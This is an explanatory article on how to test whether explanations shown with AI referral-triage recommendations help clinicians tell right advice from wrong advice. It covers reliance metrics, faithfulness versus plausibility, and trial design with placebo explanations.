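# Testing whether explanations change how clinicians act on AI triage recommendations

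## Referral triage, AI recommendations and the explanations shown with them

Referral triage is the sorting of requests for specialist care before patients are given appointments. A general practitioner (GP) or another clinician writes to a specialist service about a patient, and someone at that service decides how urgently to see the patient, which team should do it, or whether to accept the referral at all. Some AI tools now read the same referral and recommend an outcome. Many also show an explanation, meaning anything that serves as a reason for the recommendation, from shaded words in the letter to a written paragraph. Where the clinician keeps the final decision, the explanation matters for its effect on that decision, which only an experiment with clinicians can show.

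### How clinicians triage a referral by hand

A senior person with other work waiting usually reads the referral. In most rheumatology services, a consultant or senior registrar goes through the letters (Roberts, 2026, *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*). In a large London physiotherapy department, every musculoskeletal physiotherapist takes a share. The English community mental health teams studied in *A qualitative study of referral to community mental health teams in the UK* (Chew-Graham, Slade and colleagues, 2007) settled referrals in allocation meetings. The options are much the same everywhere. Hospital triage services can choose a clinical pathway, arrange an appointment, or send the request back with advice, according to REMEDY, a referral guide for GPs in the Bristol area.

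Slow triage can contribute to a patient's death. The *Interim report* (2026) from HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, describes a man with epilepsy who had repeated seizures. His GP asked neurology for advice, heard nothing for a month and sent an urgent referral. The referral went more than six weeks without a reply, and he had a seizure at home and died while it was waiting for triage. The coroner named the slow responses as one of several factors. The national standard that English hospitals are working towards is two working days for an urgent referral and five for a routine one. Choosing the wrong route can also cause harm. In another case HSSIB collected, a GP who suspected skin cancer referred the patient several times, and each time the specialists replied with advice based on a photograph. More than six months later, the patient had a melanoma that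 was more advanced than when the GP first raised the concern. HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026) concerns a problem that a triage tool would not fix, in which patients drop off the worklists in the national referral system and nobody reads their referrals.

Even a prompt and careful reader gets many referrals wrong, because the letter leaves things out. The clearest measurement comes from three Norwegian mental health centres in 2019. *The impact of referral letter quality on timely access to specialised mental health care* (Nymoen, Biringer and colleagues, 2022) compared the maximum wait a specialist set from the letter with the wait a specialist set after the service had seen the patient. The two waits were the same or close for 54% of 264 patients. Specialists working from the letter rated 27% of patients as less urgent than they were (under-triage) and 19% as more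 urgent (over-triage). Thirty-two of the under-triaged patients needed treatment within five weeks, but 24 of them had been given a maximum wait of eight weeks or more. The true error rate could be higher, since the second specialist could see the first decision and was sometimes the same person. Letter quality did not explain triage accuracy, except perhaps among the lowest-quality letters.

Readers also disagree with each other. In *Agreement and consistency in the triaging of musculoskeletal primary care referrals*, Shorthouse, Griffin and colleagues (2023) asked 29 of the London physiotherapists to choose one of ten possible outcomes for each of the same five referrals. Agreement beyond chance was 0.385, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The share who matched a senior colleague's answer ranged from 17% for a knee referral to 83% for a hand referral, though more than one clinic may have been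 a reasonable choice for the knee. In 2026, Roberts found more agreement among four rheumatologists (0.60 on the same kind of scale), but all four chose the same category for only half of 20 referrals.

These numbers complicate any study of an AI tool. The tool works from the same incomplete letter, and its developers often trained it on past triage decisions like these. When a clinician rejects its recommendation, someone has to judge which decision was correct.

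### What an AI triage tool takes in and puts out

The main input to a triage tool is the referral letter. Some tools also use blood results, patient questionnaires or the electronic health record. CHRONOSIG, a British project on referrals for difficult-to-treat depression, works from the health record. *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (2026) reports on a patient focus group about the project. Limbic Access, the commercial chatbot in *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (2026), questions patients who refer themselves and sends the clinical team a structured report with a risk level.

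Older tools convert the text of a referral letter into numbers, for instance by counting words, and a statistical classifier uses those numbers to score each possible outcome. The outcome with the highest score becomes the recommendation. Outcomes may be urgency categories, likely diagnoses, specialties, or judgements on whether a scan is justified. A large language model takes the letter and written instructions as input and generates text, so it can give a category and a rationale in the same response.

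For a long time, models judged the urgency of referrals poorly. An Australian model from 2021 sorted eye referrals into three classes and matched senior nurses on 65% of them, and a 2023 model for ear, nose and throat referrals matched clinicians' past categories on 54%. Roberts tested 23 language models in 2026 on five categories, and the best agreed with a panel of rheumatologists on 18 of 20 referrals. This is a large improvement, although the comparison slightly favours the newer models because a rheumatologist wrote the 20 letters for the study and the panel accepted either of two neighbouring categories for eight of them.

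### One referral, five explanations

Here is an invented letter to a rheumatology clinic that uses the five categories from Roberts's study: Emergency (within a day), Hyper-Urgent (a week), Urgent (a month), Semi-Urgent (three months) and Routine (twelve months).

> Thank you for seeing Mrs Tranter, a 58-year-old school cook, about her painful hands. She has osteoarthritis at the base of both thumbs (X-ray, 2021), as her mother did. The knuckles of both hands have been swollen for seven weeks, and her hands take about ninety minutes to loosen in the mornings. She is managing on ibuprofen. Her CRP is 31 and her rheumatoid factor is negative. I would be grateful for your help with her osteoarthritis.

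The tool recommends **Routine**. Suppose that a panel of rheumatologists, with time to think, chooses Urgent. New swelling, long morning stiffness and a raised CRP (a blood marker of inflammation) suggest an inflammatory arthritis on top of the old osteoarthritis, and a negative rheumatoid factor does not rule that out. Late assessment is associated with worse joints years later. The recommendation is therefore an under-triage, and the GP's framing makes this error more likely. Removing the sentence about the knuckles and changing the CRP to 3 would make Routine the right answer. The two versions form a matched pair of referrals, one with a wrong recommendation and one with a correct one.

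A **highlighted text** explanation shades "known osteoarthritis", "managing on ibuprofen" and "rheumatoid factor negative". A clinician sees at once which words influenced the recommendation, and may notice that the swollen knuckles are not shaded. Plain shading doesn't show the direction of the effect or how the model combined the words. For example, "rheumatoid factor negative" would look the same whether the model's output depended on the word "negative" or only on "rheumatoid".

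**Ranked factors** give each input a signed number, often calculated as a SHAP value. SHAP takes the gap between the model's output for a patient and its average output over a reference group, and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is the change in the output when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The shares add up exactly to the gap. If the clinic's average urgency score is 40 and Mrs Tranter scores 22, the gap of −18 might break down as osteoarthritis −16, negative rheumatoid factor −9, ibuprofen −5, CRP +7, morning stiffness +5 and swollen knuckles 0.

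That zero is the most useful number in the list, but most displays would omit it because a short list ranked by size leaves out anything the model didn't use. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 55 inputs and showed five to seven of them in each explanation of a similar kind; 30 of the 39 clinicians in the study said they preferred a short list. The shares also don't show whether the weights make medical sense. The −16 may only mean that past letters containing the word "osteoarthritis" tended to get long waits.

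**A points scorecard.** Here the whole calculation is on the screen.

| Item | Mrs Tranter | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Existing diagnosis of osteoarthritis | Yes | −3 |
| Morning stiffness over 30 minutes | Yes | +2 |
| CRP above 10 | Yes | +2 |
| Positive rheumatoid factor | No | 0 |
| GP suspects inflammatory arthritis | No | 0 |
| **Total** (below 3 Routine, 3 to 5 Semi-Urgent, 6 or more Urgent) | | **1** |

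Anyone can redo the sum, see that one item moves her down from Semi-Urgent, and notice that swollen joints are not on the card. The card does not show why osteoarthritis subtracts three points or why the cutoff is 3. If the card is the model itself, the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the output, but it may not be faithful if developers built the card afterwards to imitate a more complicated model.

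**Similar past cases.** The tool lists three earlier patients. One had thumb osteoarthritis, waited nine months and was sent home with exercises. The second had hand pain and a normal CRP, and the clinic returned her referral to the GP with advice. The third had swollen knuckles, also waited nine months, and by then had rheumatoid arthritis with joint damage. This is the only one of the five forms of explanation that shows what happened after triage, and the third patient's outcome should make a careful reader question the recommendation. But the clinician cannot tell why the software counted these three as similar, or whether it left out others that would have supported a different decision. A display that gave only the past triage category, without the outcome, would present past mistakes as precedents.

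**A rationale from a language model.** A model might write, "Mrs Tranter has established osteoarthritis, a negative rheumatoid factor and symptoms that respond to simple pain relief. There are no features of inflammatory disease, so she can safely wait for a routine appointment." This reads like a colleague's note, but the second sentence is false, and a clinician can catch the error only by going back to the letter. The text also doesn't show whether these reasons produced the category or the model composed them to fit it. What a rationale covers depends partly on the prompt. The longer of Roberts's two prompts included instructions to explain briefly why the patient could not wait longer, and to ignore pain severity and psychological impact. The danger for Mrs Tranter is waiting too long, so her clinician needs an explanation of why she could wait. The clinician would learn that pain severity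 and psychological impact had been excluded only if a rationale happened to mention it.

Research papers often use broader categories. Brown and colleagues distinguish three types of explanation. Attribution explanations include shading and ranked factors. Rule-based explanations list conditions sufficient for the output, and counterfactual explanations describe a change to the patient's data that would alter the output. A counterfactual for Mrs Tranter might be that the tool would have recommended Semi-Urgent without the diagnosis of osteoarthritis.

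### Why an accurate tool still needs a trial

If a tool is right on 18 of 20 referrals, a clinician who accepts every recommendation also gets 18 right. A clinician who catches both errors but overrules four correct recommendations gets 16. An explanation can push clinicians toward accepting recommendations or toward overruling them. It is useful if it helps them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but merely persuasive if it leads them to follow more of both. The model's accuracy, which researchers can measure without involving clinicians, doesn't show any of these effects.

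Asking clinicians what they think of explanations doesn't show whether the explanations change how they act. Brown and colleagues showed nurses and physicians five hospital patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate, with three kinds of explanation for each. On a scale from −2 to +2, average agreement that the explanation had increased trust in the model was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. But an expert had checked beforehand that all five patients looked high-risk, so the participants never saw a prediction they should have distrusted, and they didn't have to make any treatment decisions.

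The survey measured something closer to acceptability, which is how appropriate, tolerable and worthwhile clinicians judge a tool to be. Behaviour is what they do with it, such as the category they finally choose, whether they changed their minds, and how long they took. The two can differ, since a clinician may like an explanation but ignore it, or resent it but still comply. That is one reason to run a mixed-methods study, which collects numerical and qualitative data on the same question and combines them by a stated procedure. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for studies that combine measures such as diagnostic accuracy with interviews or with clinicians thinking aloud. Across the 51 imaging studies it reviews, attribution explanations more often improved clinicians' opinions, while the link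 to their decisions was less clear. Explanations that showed similar cases did somewhat better, with gains in both opinions and decisions in several studies.

There is far less evidence on referral triage. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language processing*, screened 4,225 titles and included ten studies. All ten tested a model on old referrals, and two then tested it on new ones. Those two and one other made some assessment of clinical feasibility.

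These three studies mark how far research had got, and as Lim Fung and colleagues describe them in their review, none compared clinicians' decisions with and without an explanation. A British team tested its model for inflammatory arthritis against clinicians on 88 new referrals. On a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, the model scored 0.81 (margin of error 0.08) and the clinicians 0.79 (0.09), so neither was clearly better. The test didn't measure how clinicians do with the model's help, which is what a service needs to know. The team also collected feedback on a decision-support version, and clinicians liked its explanations. A hospital in Chile used a model daily to flag misclassified referrals, and over seven months it flagged 87 of 4,472. Staff used it voluntarily, and the review doesn't report how many flags they dismissed. In the third study, two physicians interpreted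 the topics that a model had found in letters about hip and knee pain, and largely agreed on what the topics meant.

The review by Lim Fung and colleagues stopped searching in February 2024, before most of the work on language models. Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) have published a protocol for a second review, *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage of clinical referral letters*, covering January 2016 to May 2026. They plan to record under-triage, over-triage, interpretability and acceptability to clinicians. They write that they found no earlier review of the question, although the one by Lim Fung and colleagues overlaps with it heavily. They will include only studies that measure the AI's performance against a comparator or reference standard, which would exclude an experiment on explanations that reported only what clinicians did. They also do not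 plan to extract data on how often clinicians followed the advice.

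## Telling a useful explanation from a merely persuasive one

To tell a useful explanation from a merely persuasive one, researchers need to measure how often clinicians follow correct recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones, then compare both rates with those of similar clinicians who don't see the explanation. A single rate that combines correct and wrong recommendations isn't enough.

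### Four outcomes and two following rates

Every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Clinician follows | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Mrs Tranter's referral, which the tool wrongly rated Routine, belongs in the bottom row. The other referral in her matched pair, for which Routine is correct, belongs in the top row. If an explanation leads clinicians to accept Routine for both patients, they will be right about the other patient but wrong about Mrs Tranter.

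Let *p* be the tool's accuracy, *r* the following rate when the recommendation is right, and *w* the following rate when it is wrong. If there are only two options, such as urgent and routine, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer. So:

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

The first term counts the correct recommendations that clinicians left alone, and the second counts the errors they caught. If an explanation changes the two rates by Δr and Δw, subtracting the old accuracy from the new gives:

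change in accuracy = p·Δr − (1 − p)·Δw

Suppose the tool is right on 80% of referrals, and clinicians without explanations follow 70% of both its right and its wrong recommendations. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. The table adds two explanations, and the last column repeats the calculation for a tool that is right only half the time.

| Explanation | r | w | Gap (r − w) | Accuracy, p = 0.8 | Accuracy, p = 0.5 |
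|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0 | 62% | 50% |
| Merely persuasive | 80% | 80% | 0 | 68% | 50% |
| Useful | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 70% | 62.5% |

With the better tool, the persuasive explanation raises accuracy by six points and the useful one by eight, a difference few trials could detect. If the persuasive explanation had raised both r and w to 83%, the accuracies would be equal. The overall following rate is no better as a guide, because with the better tool it stays at 70% under the useful explanation. Only the gap between r and w distinguishes the two explanations. With the worse tool, the persuasive explanation does not improve accuracy, because clinicians follow one extra wrong recommendation for every extra correct one.

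Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that when people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share they follow, provided the tool beats chance. It never exceeds the tool's own accuracy. They also show that the share followed only loosely constrains final accuracy. If a tool is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%.

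A little algebra splits any result into its two sources. Write *f* for the overall following rate and *g* for the gap:

accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·f + 2p(1 − p)·g

At p = 0.8, accuracy is 0.2 + 0.6f + 0.32g. The persuasive explanation raised f by ten points, which added six points of accuracy, and the useful one raised g by 25 points, which added eight. A trial report can therefore show how much of an improvement came from clinicians following the AI more often and how much from better judgement, and a regression can test whether the explanation changed the gap, g.

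A study that reports only overall agreement can still be informative if its mix of right and wrong advice is known. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, each with three kinds of explanation. Every clinician saw five right predictions and five wrong ones, and on average they agreed with 86%. Even if they agreed with every right prediction, they must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones. The explanations may not have caused this, since no group worked without them. The right predictions also came first, which could have built up trust, and a prediction counted as right if it matched what the hospital had done during the pandemic.

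### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

Signal-detection theory makes the same distinction. It separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise from how readily the observer reports a signal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice: a right recommendation is the signal, and following it is the report. With z(x) as the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the area below it, the two quantities are:

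d′ = z(r) − z(w)

c = −½ [z(r) + z(w)]

A higher d′ means clinicians are better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. In the worked example, the persuasive explanation leaves d′ at 0 and moves c from −0.52 to −0.84. The useful one raises d′ to 0.67 and c to −0.34, so clinicians judge the advice better and are slightly less inclined to accept it.

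Under these formulas, the gap between following rates for right and wrong recommendations can change even when a clinician's discrimination (d′) does not, because the rates cannot go above 100% or below 0%. A clinician with a d′ of 1 and no leaning either way (c = 0) follows 69% of right recommendations and 31% of wrong ones, a gap of 38 points. If an explanation makes this clinician readier to accept advice (c = −1), the rates rise to 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. A sceptical clinician with the same d′ and a c of +1 follows 31% of right recommendations and 7% of wrong ones. An explanation that merely persuades this clinician into neutrality widens the gap from 24 points to 38, and so would wrongly appear useful.

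Researchers should therefore report d′ beside the gap whenever clinicians can already partly distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones and an explanation shifts how often they follow the AI. However, d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and it has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens easily if each clinician sees only three or four wrong recommendations.

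Berger and colleagues estimated how people handle advice that contradicts them, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, on skin cancer and colonoscopy. When the AI disagreed and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, meaning weak discrimination and a reluctance to switch. Four datasets, only one of them clinical, also had versions with explanations, 16 in all, and Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of change in either quantity. In the clinical dataset, dermatologists who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw plain advice.

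These rates differ from r and w because they leave out every case where the person would have agreed with the AI anyway. A clinician who never looks at the recommendation still "follows" it whenever the two happen to agree, and a good clinician will agree with right recommendations more often than with wrong ones. So r and w usually differ even without an explanation, and the evidence is how much the gap changes when one is added. Studies that record a first decision can exclude the cases where it already matched the recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this by measuring how often people correct a wrong first decision after good advice and how often they keep a right one despite bad advice.

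Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, express the distinction as two kinds of lost performance. Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Suppose a clinician and a tool disagree on 30 referrals, with the tool right on 20 and the clinician right on 10. A clinician who always knew which was right would follow the tool 20 times and get all 30 referrals right. One who follows it 22 times can get at most 28 right, so the reliance loss is two referrals. If those 22 are picked at random, the expected score is about 17, and the discrimination loss is about 11.

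The same paper reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had improved answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. For that task at least, an explanation that only made people more cautious would have barely improved their performance.

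### When under-triage is worse than over-triage

Accuracy gives equal weight to making a patient wait too long and seeing a patient too soon. Suppose 100 patients are referred to a clinic, and 30 of them are urgent. The tool rates 12 of those 30 as routine and eight of the other 70 as urgent, so it is still 80% accurate. The table uses the earlier rates at which clinicians follow the tool's recommendations and adds a "reassuring" explanation, which raises the rate to 90% for all routine recommendations and leaves it at 70% for urgent ones.

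| Explanation | Accuracy | Under-triaged patients | Over-triaged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 13.8 | 24.2 |
| Merely persuasive | 68% | 13.2 | 18.8 |
| Reassuring | 72% | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| Useful | 70% | 10.5 | 19.5 |

The reassuring explanation produces the highest accuracy, but it is the only one that increases the number of urgent patients left waiting. Compared with no explanation, it adds 2.4 under-triaged patients and removes 12.4 over-triaged ones, so it does net harm if one under-triage is worse than about five over-triages. Its gap of less than four points is a correct warning sign here, but a trial would still need to report both kinds of error to show which patients are harmed.

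How often clinicians should follow the AI also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best threshold depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome, and a person using a classifier with two outputs should set a different threshold for each. If under-triage is ten times as harmful as over-triage, a clinician should accept a routine recommendation only when its chance of being wrong is below one in eleven (9%). In the invented clinic, 12 of 74 routine recommendations (16%) are wrong. By this logic, a clinician who could not tell which ones were wrong should overrule all of them and mark every patient urgent. No clinic has the appointments for that, and each unnecessary urgent slot delays someone else, so over-triage becomes more harmful as it becomes more common. A service has to decide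 how to weigh the two errors before it sees any results.

### Decisions with more than two options

With five urgency categories, a clinician can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose wrongly. Let *k* be the share of caught errors that end in the correct category. The formula becomes:

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)·k

If k is one half, accuracy in the worked example is 59% without explanations, 66% with the persuasive one and 65% with the useful one. This reverses the order of the two explanations, so researchers who ranked them by accuracy in a trial would choose the persuasive one.

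An explanation can also affect k. A clinician who distrusts the osteoarthritis item on Mrs Tranter's scorecard and removes it gets Semi-Urgent, but the panel chose Urgent. The clinician has caught the error but only partly corrected it, which a simple count of followed and rejected recommendations would miss. With ordered categories, a trial should also record how far each decision is from the reference answer, and in which direction.

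*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) presents an extreme thought experiment in which an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let anyone see whether it is right. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. Both can tell perfectly when the AI is right, but their final accuracy depends mostly on their own skill because they have to reject its advice 90% of the time.

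### When persuasion helps patients

If a tool is accurate enough, persuading clinicians to follow it will prevent more errors than teaching them to spot its mistakes. At p = 0.95, accuracy is 0.05 + 0.90f + 0.095g. Raising the following rate f from 70% to 90% adds 18 points, while widening the gap g from zero to 25 points adds just over two. Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, where accepting more advice helps whenever the AI is more accurate than the person, even if the person is poor at telling good advice from bad.

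Fok and Weld defend following the AI in such cases. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person should take the AI's answer, but under the usual definition this would count as over-reliance in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong. They prefer to judge the strategy rather than the outcome, so following the AI is appropriate when it is more likely than the person to be right. They add that when the rules require a human to decide and the AI is better, persuasive explanations can help the pair perform as well as the AI alone.

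By contrast, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes following every recommendation as compliance, however good the results, because the person is no longer judging the advice. Fok and Weld call it naive to think that a person provides oversight if explanations have led them to trust the AI blindly, and they ask whether such an AI should work alone. A service that pays a consultant to approve every recommendation gets no more accuracy than the tool would provide by itself.

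Another, practical objection is that nobody knows p very precisely. The best score in Roberts's study, 18 out of 20, is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 68% and 99%. Accuracy also varies between types of referral. It could fall below 50% among letters like Mrs Tranter's, where the GP has suggested the wrong diagnosis, and persuading clinicians to follow the tool would then do harm. If the tool gets worse, an explanation that persuades whether or not the tool is right will still persuade clinicians to follow it.

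Persuasion can therefore be good for patients on average, and a trial that finds such a benefit should report it. But telling clinicians how accurate the tool is would be a more honest way to get that benefit. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed, people who saw the AI's answer with a statement of its accuracy did better than people who saw the answer with highlighted words. If an explanation only makes clinicians follow the tool more often, it should have to outperform a statement of the tool's accuracy.

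### Speed, accountability and teaching

An explanation may have a purpose other than improving decisions. Researchers need to choose a measure for each purpose before the trial starts. Otherwise, if an explanation doesn't improve accuracy, they can justify it afterwards by claiming it had a different purpose.

Speed is measured as time per referral. A written rationale can save time by summarising the letter, but also by leading the clinician to stop reading it. A claim of faster triage therefore needs evidence that neither w nor under-triage has increased.

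Accountability matters to clinicians even when they trust a tool. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, some of whom worried about taking responsibility for decisions made with an AI. If a patient is harmed, an investigator will want to know what produced the recommendation. A suitable test is to give reviewers a set of past errors, with and without the stored explanations, and count how many causes they identify correctly.

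Finding out whether explanations **teach** clinicians anything requires testing them later, without the tool. Fok and Weld suggest that people could learn new patterns from a model that outperforms them. They could also learn its mistakes. For example, a trainee who saw osteoarthritis at the top of the factor list every day might start giving long waits to everyone who has it.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

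For accountability, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. Being plausible, or convincing to a reader who knows medicine, is not enough. For Mrs Tranter, "the word osteoarthritis usually goes with long waits" might be faithful but would sound unconvincing, while "her symptoms respond to simple pain relief" sounds fine but may have had nothing to do with the output.

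The design of *SHIELD* (Alili, McKane and colleagues, 2026) allows an explanation to be persuasive without being useful. The system reads the radiology reports of cancer patients and recommends no referral to orthopaedic oncology, a referral, or a high-risk referral because a bone may break. One language model, RadBERT, chooses among these three classes. A second, Llama 3.1, receives the report and the chosen class and writes the reasons, without access to RadBERT's workings. Its instructions also depend on the class. If the class is no referral, Llama is told to give findings that support not referring the patient, and if it is high risk, findings that suggest a possible fracture.

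Llama therefore has to argue for whichever class RadBERT chose. On 84 test reports, RadBERT was right about all 37 patients who needed no referral, but it downgraded five of the 18 high-risk patients to an ordinary referral. For those five, the prompt asked Llama why the patient should be referred and didn't mention fracture or emergency. One would expect a merely persuasive explanation to argue for the chosen class in this way, whether or not the class was right. Llama's explanations might still help, because the prompts ask for terms and findings from the report, and a surgeon who sees "cortical destruction" among the reasons for an ordinary referral may well upgrade it. Only a trial with surgeons could show whether this benefit outweighs the risk of persuading them to accept a wrong classification.

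Alili and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales do not explain the classifier's internal mechanics, and say the aim is to match how clinicians reason. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the text as giving the reasoning that led to the classification, and they hope it will increase trust. Their evaluation compared vocabulary. An orthopaedic specialist supplied 74 terms, the rationales contained 199, and 13 appeared in both lists. A language model then scored the remaining terms for similarity in meaning, and many pairs scored highly. The paper presents "soft tissue mass" and "marrow infiltration" as a good match, at 0.85, although they are different findings. This evaluation measures plausibility at best, and no clinician made a decision with the rationales.

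Checks of faithfulness can also be weak. Bergomi and colleagues measured how often each explanation method agreed with the model it was explaining. Agreement was 100% for SHAP and 96% for a method that builds small decision trees. But SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, so perfect agreement was close to guaranteed. Two systems can also reach the same answer for different reasons. A more direct check is to delete what the explanation cites and run the model again. If a rationale names the negative rheumatoid factor, and the recommendation and its score stay the same without it, the rheumatoid factor probably wasn't the reason. This check can mislead when other words in the letter carry the same information.

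### Explanations that a clinician can check

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. They think an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. Finding a route is slow, but a person can trace the drawn one in seconds, and the check works however the AI found the route. A faithful list of a large model's thousands of weights would be useless for making a decision.

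Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, which records whether people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 24 of them, people could not use the explanation to check the AI's answer. The combination did better than both in only three of those, and in all three it had also done so with no explanation beyond a confidence score. In the other five, where people could check the answer, it did better every time. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations let people check the answer, and they did so after the studies' results had been published. Beating both the person and the AI is also a much harder test than widening the gap between r and w. Only one of the 29 results came from medicine, a study of sepsis treatment in which the explanations did not let people check the answer and did not help.

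Most triage decisions can't be checked the way a maze route can, because no quotation from a letter proves that a patient can safely wait three months. Fok and Weld note that ordinary explanations can mislead people by giving sensible reasons for a wrong answer, or bad reasons that tempt them to reject a right one. Even the maze can be checked in only one direction, since a faulty route doesn't prove that no route exists. Triage has a similar asymmetry. If the tool recommends Urgent and quotes "swollen for seven weeks", the clinician can find those words and agree. If it recommends Routine because there are "no features of inflammatory disease", the clinician has to read the whole letter to be sure. Explanations are therefore hardest to check when a mistake would mean under-triage.

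Showing the source material is one way to make checking easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and the first was small (0.26). People who were already sceptical of the AI may have been more likely to consult the evidence.

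Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that verification is necessary. An explanation can improve decisions without revealing whether a particular answer is right, if it helps people use what they already know. A note that the tool does badly on letters mentioning new joint swelling would not show whether its answer about Mrs Tranter was right, but it would prompt her clinician to reread the letter. Their argument seems right, so checkability is a good design rule with exceptions.

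Their alternative is to value an explanation by the improvement it brings to a specified decision, with a stated payoff for each outcome. They start from a proof that may surprise people who design explanations. An explanation is computed from the case and the model's output, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing from it. Explanations can help only because people fail to extract everything that is in front of them. Three quantities follow:

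- The **theoretic value** is the most that anyone could gain by using the case information perfectly, compared with making the same best choice for every case.
- The **human-complementary value** is the part of the available information that people's unaided decisions do not already capture.
- The **behavioural value** is the difference in average payoff between people who receive the explanation and people who do not, which a randomised trial can measure.

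The first two can prevent a wasted trial. If consultants already extract nearly everything useful from a letter, no explanation will improve their decisions much, and a pilot without explanations would reveal this. When Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the method to an earlier experiment on judging the tone of product reviews, they found that the explanations offered people almost nothing new, and the measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. In their medical example, about whether to order a biopsy, the "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about doctors.

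Like accuracy, the behavioural value can rise when an explanation merely persuades people to follow the AI more. In their reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The random highlights were a placebo explanation, with no information about the review or the model. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so almost anything that made people follow the AI more would have helped. By the formula for f and g, an increase of less than ten points in indiscriminate following could produce the whole seven-point gain.

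## Choosing the comparison groups, the order of events and the setting

Most of the gain in the hotel-review experiment had nothing to do with which words the software highlighted, and researchers could tell this only because the experiment included random highlights. A trial of triage explanations can include four groups. One works without AI, and the other three all see the same recommendations, one with no explanation, one with a placebo explanation and one with the real explanation.

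### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone, against no AI | The recommendation, plus the belief that an AI is helping |
| Placebo explanation, against recommendation alone | The presence of something that looks like a reason |
| Real explanation, against placebo explanation | The information in the explanation |
| Real explanation, against recommendation alone | The full effect of adding the explanation |
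| Real explanation, against no AI | The whole tool |

The comparison in the last row does not measure the explanation's effect. Suppose clinicians get 55% of referrals right on their own and 70% with the full tool. That 15-point gain would be the same whether adding the explanation to the recommendation raised their accuracy from 62% to 70% or lowered it from 75% to 70%.

Both patterns appear in real data. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with a simulated AI, one on heart tracings (ECGs) and one on knee MRI scans. In one arm of the ECG experiment, novices got 45% right unaided, 63% after seeing the AI's diagnosis and 67% after also reading an explanation, so 18 of the 22 points gained came before the explanation appeared. In the knee experiment, the less experienced radiologists scored 77% unaided, 84% with the AI's diagnosis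 alone and 73% with the diagnosis and explanations. The diagnosis seems to have helped them and the explanations seem to have more than cancelled the benefit, though there were only four of these radiologists. Comparing only the unaided scores with the scores for the whole tool would make the AI look slightly harmful.

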